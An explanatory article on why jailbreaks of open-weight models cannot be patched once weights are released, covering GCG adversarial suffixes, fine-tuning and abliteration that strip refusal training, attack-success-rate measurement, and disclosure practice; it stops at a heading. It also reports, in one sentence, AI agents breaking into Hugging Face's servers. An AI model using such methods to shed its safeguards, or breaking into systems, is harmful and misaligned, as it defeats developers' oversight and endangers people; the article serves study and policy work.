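# Jailbreaks of open-weight models that developers cannot patch after release

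## Open weights, safeguards and what a patch is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen series, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers usually train these models, as they do hosted chatbots, to refuse requests for things such as weapon designs. A jailbreak is any method that makes a model comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. After someone publishes a jailbreak, a developer can change the model on its own servers, but it cannot change copies that other people have downloaded.

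### What a download contains

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes a continuation. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* divides a model into its architecture (the plan of the computation), its parameters, and the inference code that runs the computation. Most of the parameters are weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's outputs. A large model has billions of them. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights.

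Someone who downloads an open-weight model receives a checkpoint and whatever else is needed to run it. They can then use the model on a private or rented machine without any connection to its developer. The largest models still require substantial computing power and skill to run.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) separates "open-weight" from "open source" because the download usually lacks the training data and the training code. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licence conditions and inference code only, so most specialists do not count them as open source. The Open Source Initiative reserves the term for models whose developers also share information about the data and the code that produced the parameters. The distinction matters less for jailbreaks than for research, since the weights alone are enough to run a model and alter it.

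A served model is one that users reach only through a provider's app or API (an interface through which other programs send requests), while the weights stay on machines that the provider controls. Some providers let customers fine-tune a served model, which means training it further on their own examples. Researchers have weakened safeguards this way too, but the provider runs the fine-tuning and can stop offering it.

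Anyone who has the weights also has white-box access, meaning they can read the weights, the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while handling a request) and its gradients (which show how a small change anywhere would alter the output). Tampering means any change to a released model's weights or activations, whether for an ordinary purpose, such as teaching the model legal vocabulary, or to stop it refusing requests.

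### Where a safeguard can sit

Developers can apply the earliest safeguard by filtering the training data, for example by removing technical material on dangerous pathogens so that the model never learns it. Filtering at this scale is expensive, and it removes some harmless text while missing some harmful text. The same text can also be harmful in one context and useful in another.

Refusal training follows the first and longest phase of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. In the most common form, human annotators rate the model's answers, and further training shifts the weights towards highly rated answers, including polite refusals. Developers add adversarial training, in which they construct jailbreaks themselves and train the model to withstand them. Neither step usually removes the underlying knowledge, so a model that refuses to answer a question may well still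 hold the answer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge from the first phase is hard to remove.

Other protections, called system-level safeguards, lie outside the weights. A provider can screen requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, typically with classifiers, which are smaller models that sort safe text from unsafe. As Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, a traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, and changing its policy usually means retraining it. The newer gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy as input each time it runs, so an operator can change the rules by editing the text. Providers also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives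 before the user's words, and they can change it with almost no effort.

Finally, a provider can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse, limit the number of requests and close accounts. Anthropic closed accounts after it found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

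A downloaded model carries only the safeguards that training put into its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the social enterprise Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. That is slightly too narrow, because the effects of filtering the training data also remain in the weights, and the framework itself treats filtering as one of the more durable defences. Every other safeguard depends on whoever runs the copy. A developer can publish a filter with the model, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard with open weights (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*), but the person running the model can leave the filter off. Casper and colleagues call such external tools valuable to release but trivial to disable.

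OpenAI made the same distinction for its own open models in the *gpt-oss model card*, where it warned that some businesses would need extra safeguards to replicate the protections built into the products it runs itself. It called the document a "model card" rather than its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems around the model.

### What counts as a patch

A patch here means any change made after a model's release that stops a known jailbreak from working or stops a known person from using it. It can be a new checkpoint with further refusal training, a new filter, a changed system prompt or a ban. A developer can patch a model it serves, but a patch for a downloaded model has no effect until the person running that copy applies it.

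| Patch | Served model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | The provider replaces the weights on its servers | Each person running a copy must fetch the new files and stop using the old ones |
| New filter | The provider installs it | Each person running a copy must install it and leave it on |
| Changed system prompt | The provider edits the text | Each person running a copy must adopt the new text |
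| Ban | The provider closes the account | No one can impose it, since a private copy needs no account |

In the middle column, one company makes the change and every user gets it, whether they want it or not. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. In the right-hand column, the patch works only for people who choose to install it, and the people it is meant to stop have every reason not to. Quite a few others may install it. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines, for example, has good reason to want a safer version.

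Many people use open-weight models through a third company that hosts them. Like the provider in the middle column, the host can filter its own customers' traffic, update the model they use and ban them. But those customers can switch to another host or download the weights themselves.

In 2026, the British security firm Mindgard reported a jailbreak of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 model. Mindgard got the model to produce dangerous material by interfering with its system instructions, without changing any weights. It alerted Moonshot but had heard nothing back, CBS News reported. A prompt reply would have helped only the users of Moonshot's own service, because it would not have changed the copies on other people's machines.

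### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak's strength by its attack success rate. They apply the attack to each request on a list of harmful requests, and a grader decides whether the answer counts as a success. The grader may be a person, a list of typical refusal phrases or another language model. The rate is the share of requests that succeeded at least once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals achieved rather than attacks that worked. If someone asks each of 50 questions 100 times and gets exactly one usable answer to each of 25 questions, the rate is 50%, although 4,975 of the 5,000 answers failed.

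The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31% on the same Llama 2 model, and found that the first had 392 answers per request to choose from while the second had one. They also sent a Llama 2 model 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and reached an 83% success rate without a jailbreak. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on those requests, with a somewhat different grader.

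Harmless requests in a test set can inflate a model's attack success rate, because reasonable answers to them count as successful attacks. Some of those 160 requests were hardly harmful, such as one that asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten that were supposed to breach OpenAI's rules on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable.

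Results differ even more between graders. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests each. Attacks that translate the request into a language rare in training data were counted as successful in 96.0% of cases when the grader only looked for refusal phrases, and in 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read the answers and found one reason for the gap. In 31 of 50 final responses, one model had only translated the question back into English, which is not a refusal but gives little help. Which grader is stricter also depends on the attack. An attack built on fictional scenarios scored zero with a third grader, a trained classifier, and 37.3% with the language model.

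A grader's errors can also make two equally vulnerable models look different. The expected score is the share of attempts that the grader correctly counts as successes plus the share that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true success rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. If its errors are mostly false alarms on one model and mostly misses on the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Human graders only partly solve this problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports agreement of 0.823, on a scale where 1 is perfect, between the people who labelled one widely used kind of test set, so some apparent grader errors may be due to doubtful labels.

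Two rates are comparable when the requests, the number of attempts, the model's settings and the grader match, and when the grader errs about equally for both. Rates from separate papers seldom meet these conditions. Even when they do, they measure compliance, not harm done. A rate based on a single attempt is also a poor guide to a downloaded model, because a provider can notice a customer who sends the same request 100 times, but nobody monitors requests on a private machine. Nguyen and colleagues found that one Llama 2 model answered none of their 50 plain requests when asked once. When they asked 100 times, the language-model grader accepted at least one answer for half of the requests. The model dates from 2023 and some of those answers were incoherent, so the 50% figure should not be applied to current models.

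### Why developers publish weights

Developers lose control of a model when they release its weights, but the release offers benefits that many users cannot get from a served model. Scientists who study how a model computes its answers need its weights and activations, and outside auditors can use them to check a developer's claims more thoroughly. An organisation can also keep sensitive records private by running the model on its own premises instead of sending the records to a third party.

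Open weights also save money. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a university or small company can build on a published one instead. Users can customise it, for instance for medical note-taking or for a minority language that no large provider supports. They also do not depend on one supplier's prices, rules or survival. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards of leading closed models had misclassified the work as an attack.

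Much of this appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. It is advocacy, and many signatories sell the chips, hosting or software that open models need. Developers also have commercial motives, since a model gains users and influence when others build on it. The signatories nonetheless accept that the original developer cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, though they dispute that this justifies a ban.

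Developers who publish weights therefore know in advance that they cannot patch a jailbreak out of the copies. Has this changed which models they release, or what they claim about the safety of those models?

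## Why a served model can be repaired and a released one cannot

When a provider learns of a jailbreak in a model it serves, it can reproduce the attack, put a filter in front of the model as a stopgap, retrain the model, move every user to the repaired version and watch for the attack to return. It can do all of this without asking users to do anything. A developer that has released its weights can still do some of this, but it cannot replace the old version everywhere, which makes the other steps much less useful.

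### Repairing a served model

Anthropic went through most of these steps with its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, as the company describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past the model's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and, three days after the model's release, imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

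Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and ran its own tests. Many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, which also suited its interests. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Requests that the classifier blocks go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

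The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day with the classifier already in place. They could not keep the version without it, even though the classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous.

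Here the filter was the whole repair, since Anthropic's account mentions no change to the model's weights. A provider that wants the model itself to resist the reported attack can add it to adversarial training and later replace the checkpoint on its servers, while the filter blocks the attack until then. To catch new attacks, Anthropic said a team would monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it announced a programme through which security researchers can submit what they find. It also reviews past usage for patterns of misuse.

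Some providers neglect repairs they could make. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it but make it hard for outsiders to tell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, and most of these bind researchers to secrecy. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google says jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

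Other testers have had better experiences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the testing organisation FAR.AI, Davies described how his team found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's classifiers, reported them and worked with the companies on fixes.

Even a diligent provider has to keep making repairs. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. In research by one of the two critics, combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Repairing a served model blocks one known technique for everyone, so attackers have to find another.

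### An attack on open and served models at once

The Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack worked on both downloaded and served models, so it is useful for comparing the two. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, described the attack. They submitted the paper on 27 July 2023, days after Meta released Llama 2.

GCG is an automated search for adversarial suffixes, which are pieces of text that make a model more likely to comply when added to the end of a request. These suffixes often look like gibberish to people. The search targets suffixes that make the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that begins this way tends to go on to answer the request.

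A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and the search tries to raise the probability of an agreeing answer. There are far too many possible suffixes to test them all. Gradients make the search practical because they indicate which changes to the text are likely to raise that probability, so the computer can concentrate on those. Zou and colleagues also searched for suffixes that worked on several requests and several models at once, which made them more likely to work on others.

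Computing gradients requires white-box access, which a developer cannot withdraw once people have downloaded the weights. If Meta took the Llama 2 files off its website, anyone with a copy could still compute the same gradients.

Attacking open models directly, Zou and colleagues found a single suffix for a set of harmful requests, then tested it on requests not used in the search. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna, a small open model trained on ChatGPT's answers, and on 84% with a small chat version of Llama 2. An earlier automated method also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama 2, so the improvement was mainly on the more resistant model.

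The researchers then added suffixes made on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, to 388 harmful requests and sent these to served models whose weights they could not access.

| Served model in 2023 | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

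The last column contains the figures people usually quote, although the paper's body text gives slightly higher ones for the two GPT models. In that column, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked, one of which was the other three joined together. Trying more suffixes raises the success rate, so the third column better shows what one suffix could do.

Zou and colleagues doubted that the differences between the companies reflected robustness alone. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, so it was in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers carry over much better between a model and its copies than between unrelated models. An earlier Claude model complied with 47.9% of the requests when the researchers tried all four suffixes, so Claude 2's low figure does not mean that Anthropic's models in general resisted the attack.

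### What the companies did about GCG

According to the paper, the researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication. Metz (2023), in *The New York Times*, listed the same companies except Meta and dated the disclosure to earlier in the week of publication, which left little time for repairs.

The three companies with served chatbots responded without announcing a specific fix. Anthropic said it was researching ways to thwart such attacks and had more work to do. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was consistently working to make its models more robust. Google said its Bard chatbot already had guardrails like those the researchers proposed and that it would keep improving them. Metz reported only Meta's general case for openness, that sharing the technology would speed up progress and help people understand the risks.

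At least two of the companies probably did change something. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a repeat of part of the transfer experiment did not reproduce the published success rates for GPT-4 and, to some extent, for PaLM 2. It suggests that OpenAI and Google had patched their models or found workarounds, but this is an inference from a single trial, and neither company confirmed it. Some attacks still succeeded on both models.

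Zou and colleagues wrote on the project's website that they expected some of the published suffixes to stop working after a while, but they did not know how anyone could fix the underlying weakness. One of them, Zico Kolter, told Metz that people could create as many such attacks as they wanted in a short time. Schneier on Security noted in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023) that OpenAI could patch the string in the example, but that there were "infinitely more where that came from".

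*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 suffixes, each generated on a small version of Google's open model Gemma 2 for a single harmful request. The suffixes varied considerably in strength, but most also worked on other requests. A list of banned strings would therefore have to grow as fast as attackers could generate new suffixes.

A defence can instead target a weakness the suffixes share, which is that random changes to their characters tend to break them. SmoothLLM makes such changes to each incoming request, usually leaving the request itself readable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG suffixes to below 1% on every model tested, open or served. But SmoothLLM works outside the weights, so someone attacking a downloaded model can run the model without it.

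### The same steps for Llama 2

People can report jailbreaks to an open model's developer if the developer accepts reports. The GCG researchers say they shared their results with Meta before publishing them. The provider of a served model can also find some jailbreaks in its own logs, but the developer of an open model learns only of those that people report or publish.

Attacks on a released model are easier to reproduce than attacks on a served one, because a released checkpoint does not change. Researchers who retested GPT-4 got a weaker result but could not tell whether a patch had caused it, since they could not inspect the model or go back to the earlier version. Anyone repeating the Llama 2 experiment can download the same weights the original team used, and researchers were still running jailbreaks on Llama 2 in 2026.

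The cycle first fails at the stopgap filter, because Meta cannot install one on anyone else's machine. Retraining works better at first. Meta can train a corrected checkpoint, and there is reason to think old suffixes would fail on it. *Snare* (2026) used a lightweight form of fine-tuning to add a defence to open models from three families. Suffixes made on the original models worked well on those models and almost never on the defended copies.

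In the same experiments, the original checkpoints remained as vulnerable as before, so this does not repair the release. A developer cannot recall the old checkpoint or check how many people have switched.

Once a model is released, its developer has almost no data for monitoring jailbreaks. Meta cannot tell whether, or how often, anyone still uses a GCG suffix on a private copy of Llama 2, whereas Anthropic can count how often its new classifier stops the reported technique and see whether users find a way around it.

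This also makes delayed disclosure less useful. In computer security, researchers commonly give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to adopt the same practice. With a served model, researchers can publish once the provider has installed the fix, when the details are of little use to an attacker. But an attack on a released checkpoint works for as long as someone keeps the original weights, so delaying publication only postpones its use.

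### An illustration of exposure

The numbers in this example are invented, except the 84% success rate, which is GCG's result on Llama 2. Suppose that 1,000 people run copies of an open model, and that ten of them want its help to do harm while the other 990 have ordinary purposes. A published suffix succeeds on 84% of harmful requests with the original checkpoint and on 1% with a corrected one. The developer releases the correction, and 800 people adopt it, all of them users with ordinary purposes.

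If every copy counts equally, the average success rate falls from 84% to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 84% = 17.6%. But the ten attackers kept the original checkpoint, so none of their attempts encounter the fix, and their suffix still succeeds 84% of the time.

Wider adoption lowers the average success rate but not the attackers' rate. If all 990 ordinary users switch, the average falls to about 1.8%, while the attackers' rate stays at 84%. In general, if a share *a* of users adopts the correction, and the success rates on the old and new checkpoints are *s*<sub>old</sub> and *s*<sub>new</sub>, the average is *a* × *s*<sub>new</sub> + (1 − *a*) × *s*<sub>old</sub>. An attacker who can pick either checkpoint gets the larger of *s*<sub>old</sub> and *s*<sub>new</sub>, regardless of *a*.

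The correction still helps people who install it. Some of them will run the model in a public product, such as a shop's customer service chatbot, where a stranger might type in an adversarial suffix. The stranger can only attack the checkpoint the shop has installed, so whether the shop adopts the corrected version matters for attacks of this kind.

Ordinary software patches mostly protect the person who installs them. Someone with an outdated web browser is putting their own computer at risk, so they have a reason to update it. Someone who runs an outdated language model to misuse it has no such reason, because other people bear the risk.

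On a served model, the ten attackers also get the corrected checkpoint, and the published suffix works for them only 1% of the time. They can look for a new attack or switch to a different model. Being able to switch models limits what any single repair achieves, as Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests.

### Open models as test benches

GCG also affected companies that had kept their weights private. Developing a jailbreak takes a lot of trial and error, which a provider may notice and stop. With an open model, an attacker can do that work in private, using gradients, and send only the finished text to the served model. OpenAI could change GPT-4 so that a suffix made on Vicuna no longer worked, but it could not stop people from using Vicuna to make another.

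The Center for AI Safety, where one of GCG's authors worked, blamed Meta's release policy in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17*. It argued that studying Llama 2 had allowed the researchers to design attacks that also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. But the suffixes in the main transfer experiment came from Vicuna and Guanaco, so withholding Llama 2 would not have prevented that experiment. Defenders also use open models this way. The work on SmoothLLM and *Snare* depended on attacks that the researchers could generate and study freely.

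Adversarial suffixes still work on open models, and some transfer between them. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on a less strictly trained Qwen model than Qwen's did on Llama. Results against newer served models are much weaker than in 2023. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a suffix made on Vicuna with an improved search method succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

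The most recent evidence comes from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), which tested a related attack called prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI system reads while working for somebody else. The goal was to make the system take an unauthorised action, which is harder than getting it to agree to a request. Text found with GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attempts on a small Qwen model, and text optimised on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. A different method, in which one language model writes attacks and revises them after seeing the target's responses, succeeded in 45.2% of attempts on the Qwen model and about 5% on GPT-5. That method needs no gradients, and an attacker can use it directly against a served model.

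These results suggest that small open models have become poor tools for developing suffix attacks on leading served models. They are weaker evidence about large open models, because both studies made their suffixes on models with only a few billion parameters.

Zou and colleagues suggested, to explain their GPT-3.5 result, that attacks carry over best to the model whose answers an open model learned from. If so, an open model trained on a current served model's output could be a better test bench for attacks on that model than Vicuna is now. They proposed to test this by building such copies of GPT-4 and Claude. The question has some practical importance. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported in 2026 that US companies accuse Chinese developers, many of whose best models are open, of training on American models' output.

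Someone who only wants harmful answers from the open model itself has less need for adversarial suffixes, because they can change the weights so that the model stops refusing.

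## How refusal training is removed from downloaded weights

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so a person who suppresses the refusals can get at that knowledge. People who have the weights can suppress the refusals by training the model further or by editing the weights directly, a method researchers call abliteration.

Refusing a request also seems to be separate from recognising that it is harmful. *Minionese* (2026) summarises experiments from the previous year that distinguished the signal inside a model that a request is harmful from the signal that makes the model refuse. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the harmfulness signal remained.

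### Removal by further training

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* how little further training is needed to undo refusal training. They fine-tuned a small chat version of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosts, on up to 100 harmful examples. They then sent both models 330 other requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers that received the most harmful score.

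| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 10 harmful examples | 50.0% | 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 80.0% | 91.8% |
| Alpaca, a harmless dataset | 16.1% | 31.8% |
| Dolly, a harmless dataset | 12.1% | 23.9% |

The companies had used thousands or even millions of examples to make these models safe. Qi and colleagues concluded that this safety training had changed the models only superficially.

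Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's service for less than $0.20, and the company's checks flagged none of their 100 harmful examples. They told OpenAI before publishing, so it could tighten those checks. OpenAI could also add refusal examples to every customer's training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 such examples into the harmful set, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model with harmful intent can leave these examples out.

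Training on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers, also weakened the refusals, as the last two rows of the table show. The "None" row is only an approximate baseline for these rows because the starting rates varied with the system prompt, though none exceeded 5.5%. A school that trains an open model to tutor its pupils could therefore weaken the model's safeguards without noticing. Refusals weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other requests. Qi and colleagues suspected that the companies' safety data had covered some topics better than others, but they could not rule out a cause in the earlier training.

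In the same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported similar results for the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. The researchers used a lightweight form of fine-tuning on a single GPU and spent less than $200, including the cost of producing the training examples.

The modified model refused five of the 520 harmful requests in a public set. On the researchers' own set of 783, the original model refused 744 and the modified model refused five. Adding 103 questions about copyright, a topic absent from the fine-tuning data, raised the modified model's overall refusal rate to 1.9%. This implies that it refused about a dozen of the copyright questions, so the removal of refusals carried over to a new topic but was less complete there.

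The modified model scored slightly higher than the original on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects (63% versus 62%), and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (83% versus 82%). Lermen and colleagues measured how often the model refused, which does not show how accurate its harmful answers were. They published neither the modified weights nor their training data.

*Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that the computing time needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. In its tests, standard fine-tuning removed the safeguards of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. That figure covers only GPU rental, so it is not directly comparable with the $200.

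### Refusal as a single direction

Abliteration came out of research into how models refuse. A model's activations at any point in its computation are a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a location in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular way for the numbers to change together.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., June 2024) reported one direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 chat models. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

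The researchers could make the change permanent by editing the weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this cost less than $5 in computing, and unlike earlier fine-tuning attacks, it required no examples of harmful answers. They tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests. The three Qwen models complied with 78% to 84% of them. The three Llama 2 models complied with 4% to 23% when the researchers kept Meta's standard system prompt, and 61% to 80% when they left it out. Since anyone running a private copy can leave out the system prompt, the higher figures better describe what the edit makes possible.

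The same direction may partly explain why adversarial suffixes work. In one small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix strongly suppressed the direction, so that harmful requests produced activations much like those of harmless ones. They examined only that model and one suffix.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks the model could not do. Several components of refusal also remained after the researchers removed a direction, although suppressing one direction was enough to disable most refusals in 2024 models.

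Arditi and colleagues thought their method made misuse only slightly easier, because people already knew that fine-tuning could remove refusals. They may have underestimated how much easier other people would make the method to use. Within two years, free software had automated the whole process.

### Less skill and larger models

In a May 2026 investigation, *Financial Times* journalists used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware (carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The modified model then answered questions that the original had refused. The article gives examples of these answers but no refusal rate, so the test is better evidence of how easy removal has become than of how complete it is.

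The tool's author told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google said abliteration was a known challenge for all open models, and Meta declined to comment.

Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice sells safety testing to AI developers, told NPR that removing refusal training used to take a senior data scientist, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 could now do it (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, NPR story published by WXXI News). A laptop of that kind can handle only fairly small models.

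The largest model in a published removal experiment is Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) tried to remove only its cybersecurity refusals and keep the rest. They work for Cracken AI, a security company, and wanted a model that would help with the authorised attacks such companies carry out to find weaknesses in computer systems.

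On the researchers' own test set, refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%. Refusals on four other topics fell from 100% to between 44% and 88%, and the model still refused every request for explicit content. The effect was much weaker on requests from three public test sets, where refusals fell from 88% to 51% on cybercrime and from 100% to 88% on chemical and biological topics.

Hadetskyi and colleagues explain the gap by noting that their modified models complied less readily the more a request differed from those used in the modification. The 7% figure therefore overstates how thoroughly they removed cybersecurity refusals. But they were also trying to leave other refusals intact, and they report that publicly available modified versions of Kimi K2 refuse only 0% to 20% of requests on any topic.

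The researchers applied the same method to 23 other models, and the results varied widely. Refusals fell by 38.9 percentage points in a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, but by only 1.4 points in a Qwen model of the same generation with 14 billion. They did not change in a large Mistral model. Size alone evidently does not protect a model. Nor does resistance to this one method guarantee protection, because the researchers note that existing tools can remove refusals from the models that resisted it, though only on all topics at once.

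They detected refusals with a list of typical phrases, which can give misleading rates. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a phrase list counted 43.3% of nearly 72,000 answers from 74 models as refusals, while a trained classifier counted 35.0%. The study also compared newer models with their predecessors and found that removing refusal training had not become uniformly harder.

Hardware limits who can work with the largest models. The Kimi K2 checkpoint takes up more than 1.1 terabytes, and the Cracken AI researchers used a server with eight high-end GPUs. In CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley, director of the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, says the newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it too large for a home computer. He adds that this obstacle disappears once somebody with enough hardware offers a modified copy as an online service. He wrote in July 2026 that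 nobody outside Moonshot could say how K3 would behave once someone tried to remove its safeguards.

### How many modified models there are

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already modified. NPR reported at the end of May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. By the start of October 2026, CBS News had found more than 8,000 search results for "abliterated" on the site.

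*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), an earlier and broader count, identified 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files) by searching Hugging Face for about twenty terms. Some of these terms, such as "roleplay", need not refer to refusal removal, so comparing this count with the 8,000 from CBS News does not show that the number has stayed flat for a year. NPR and CBS may also have searched differently, so the difference between their figures does not show that people added 2,000 models in four months.

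The largest figure comes from the creator of the tool used in the *Financial Times* test. He said people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models since its release in 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. *The Irish Times* reports both numbers as his claims.

All these counts depend on what uploaders write, so they miss modified models with neutral names and include models that comply less than their names suggest. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models, so the labels are usually informative. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

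Downloads are a poor measure of users. A person who runs a model on temporary rented machines may download it again each time, and Hugging Face does not publish figures per user. It also hides or does not track downloads for some repositories. A company, however, can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Hosting of this kind was still rare for modified models in October 2025, when the study found only one among 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models. The top 5% of uploaders account for over 60% of downloads.

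The counts don't show what people do with the models. WXXI News describes accounts that said they had generated pornography, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack. It also mentions legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist plots. Because the models run on private machines, nobody can say how common each use is.

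### Side effects

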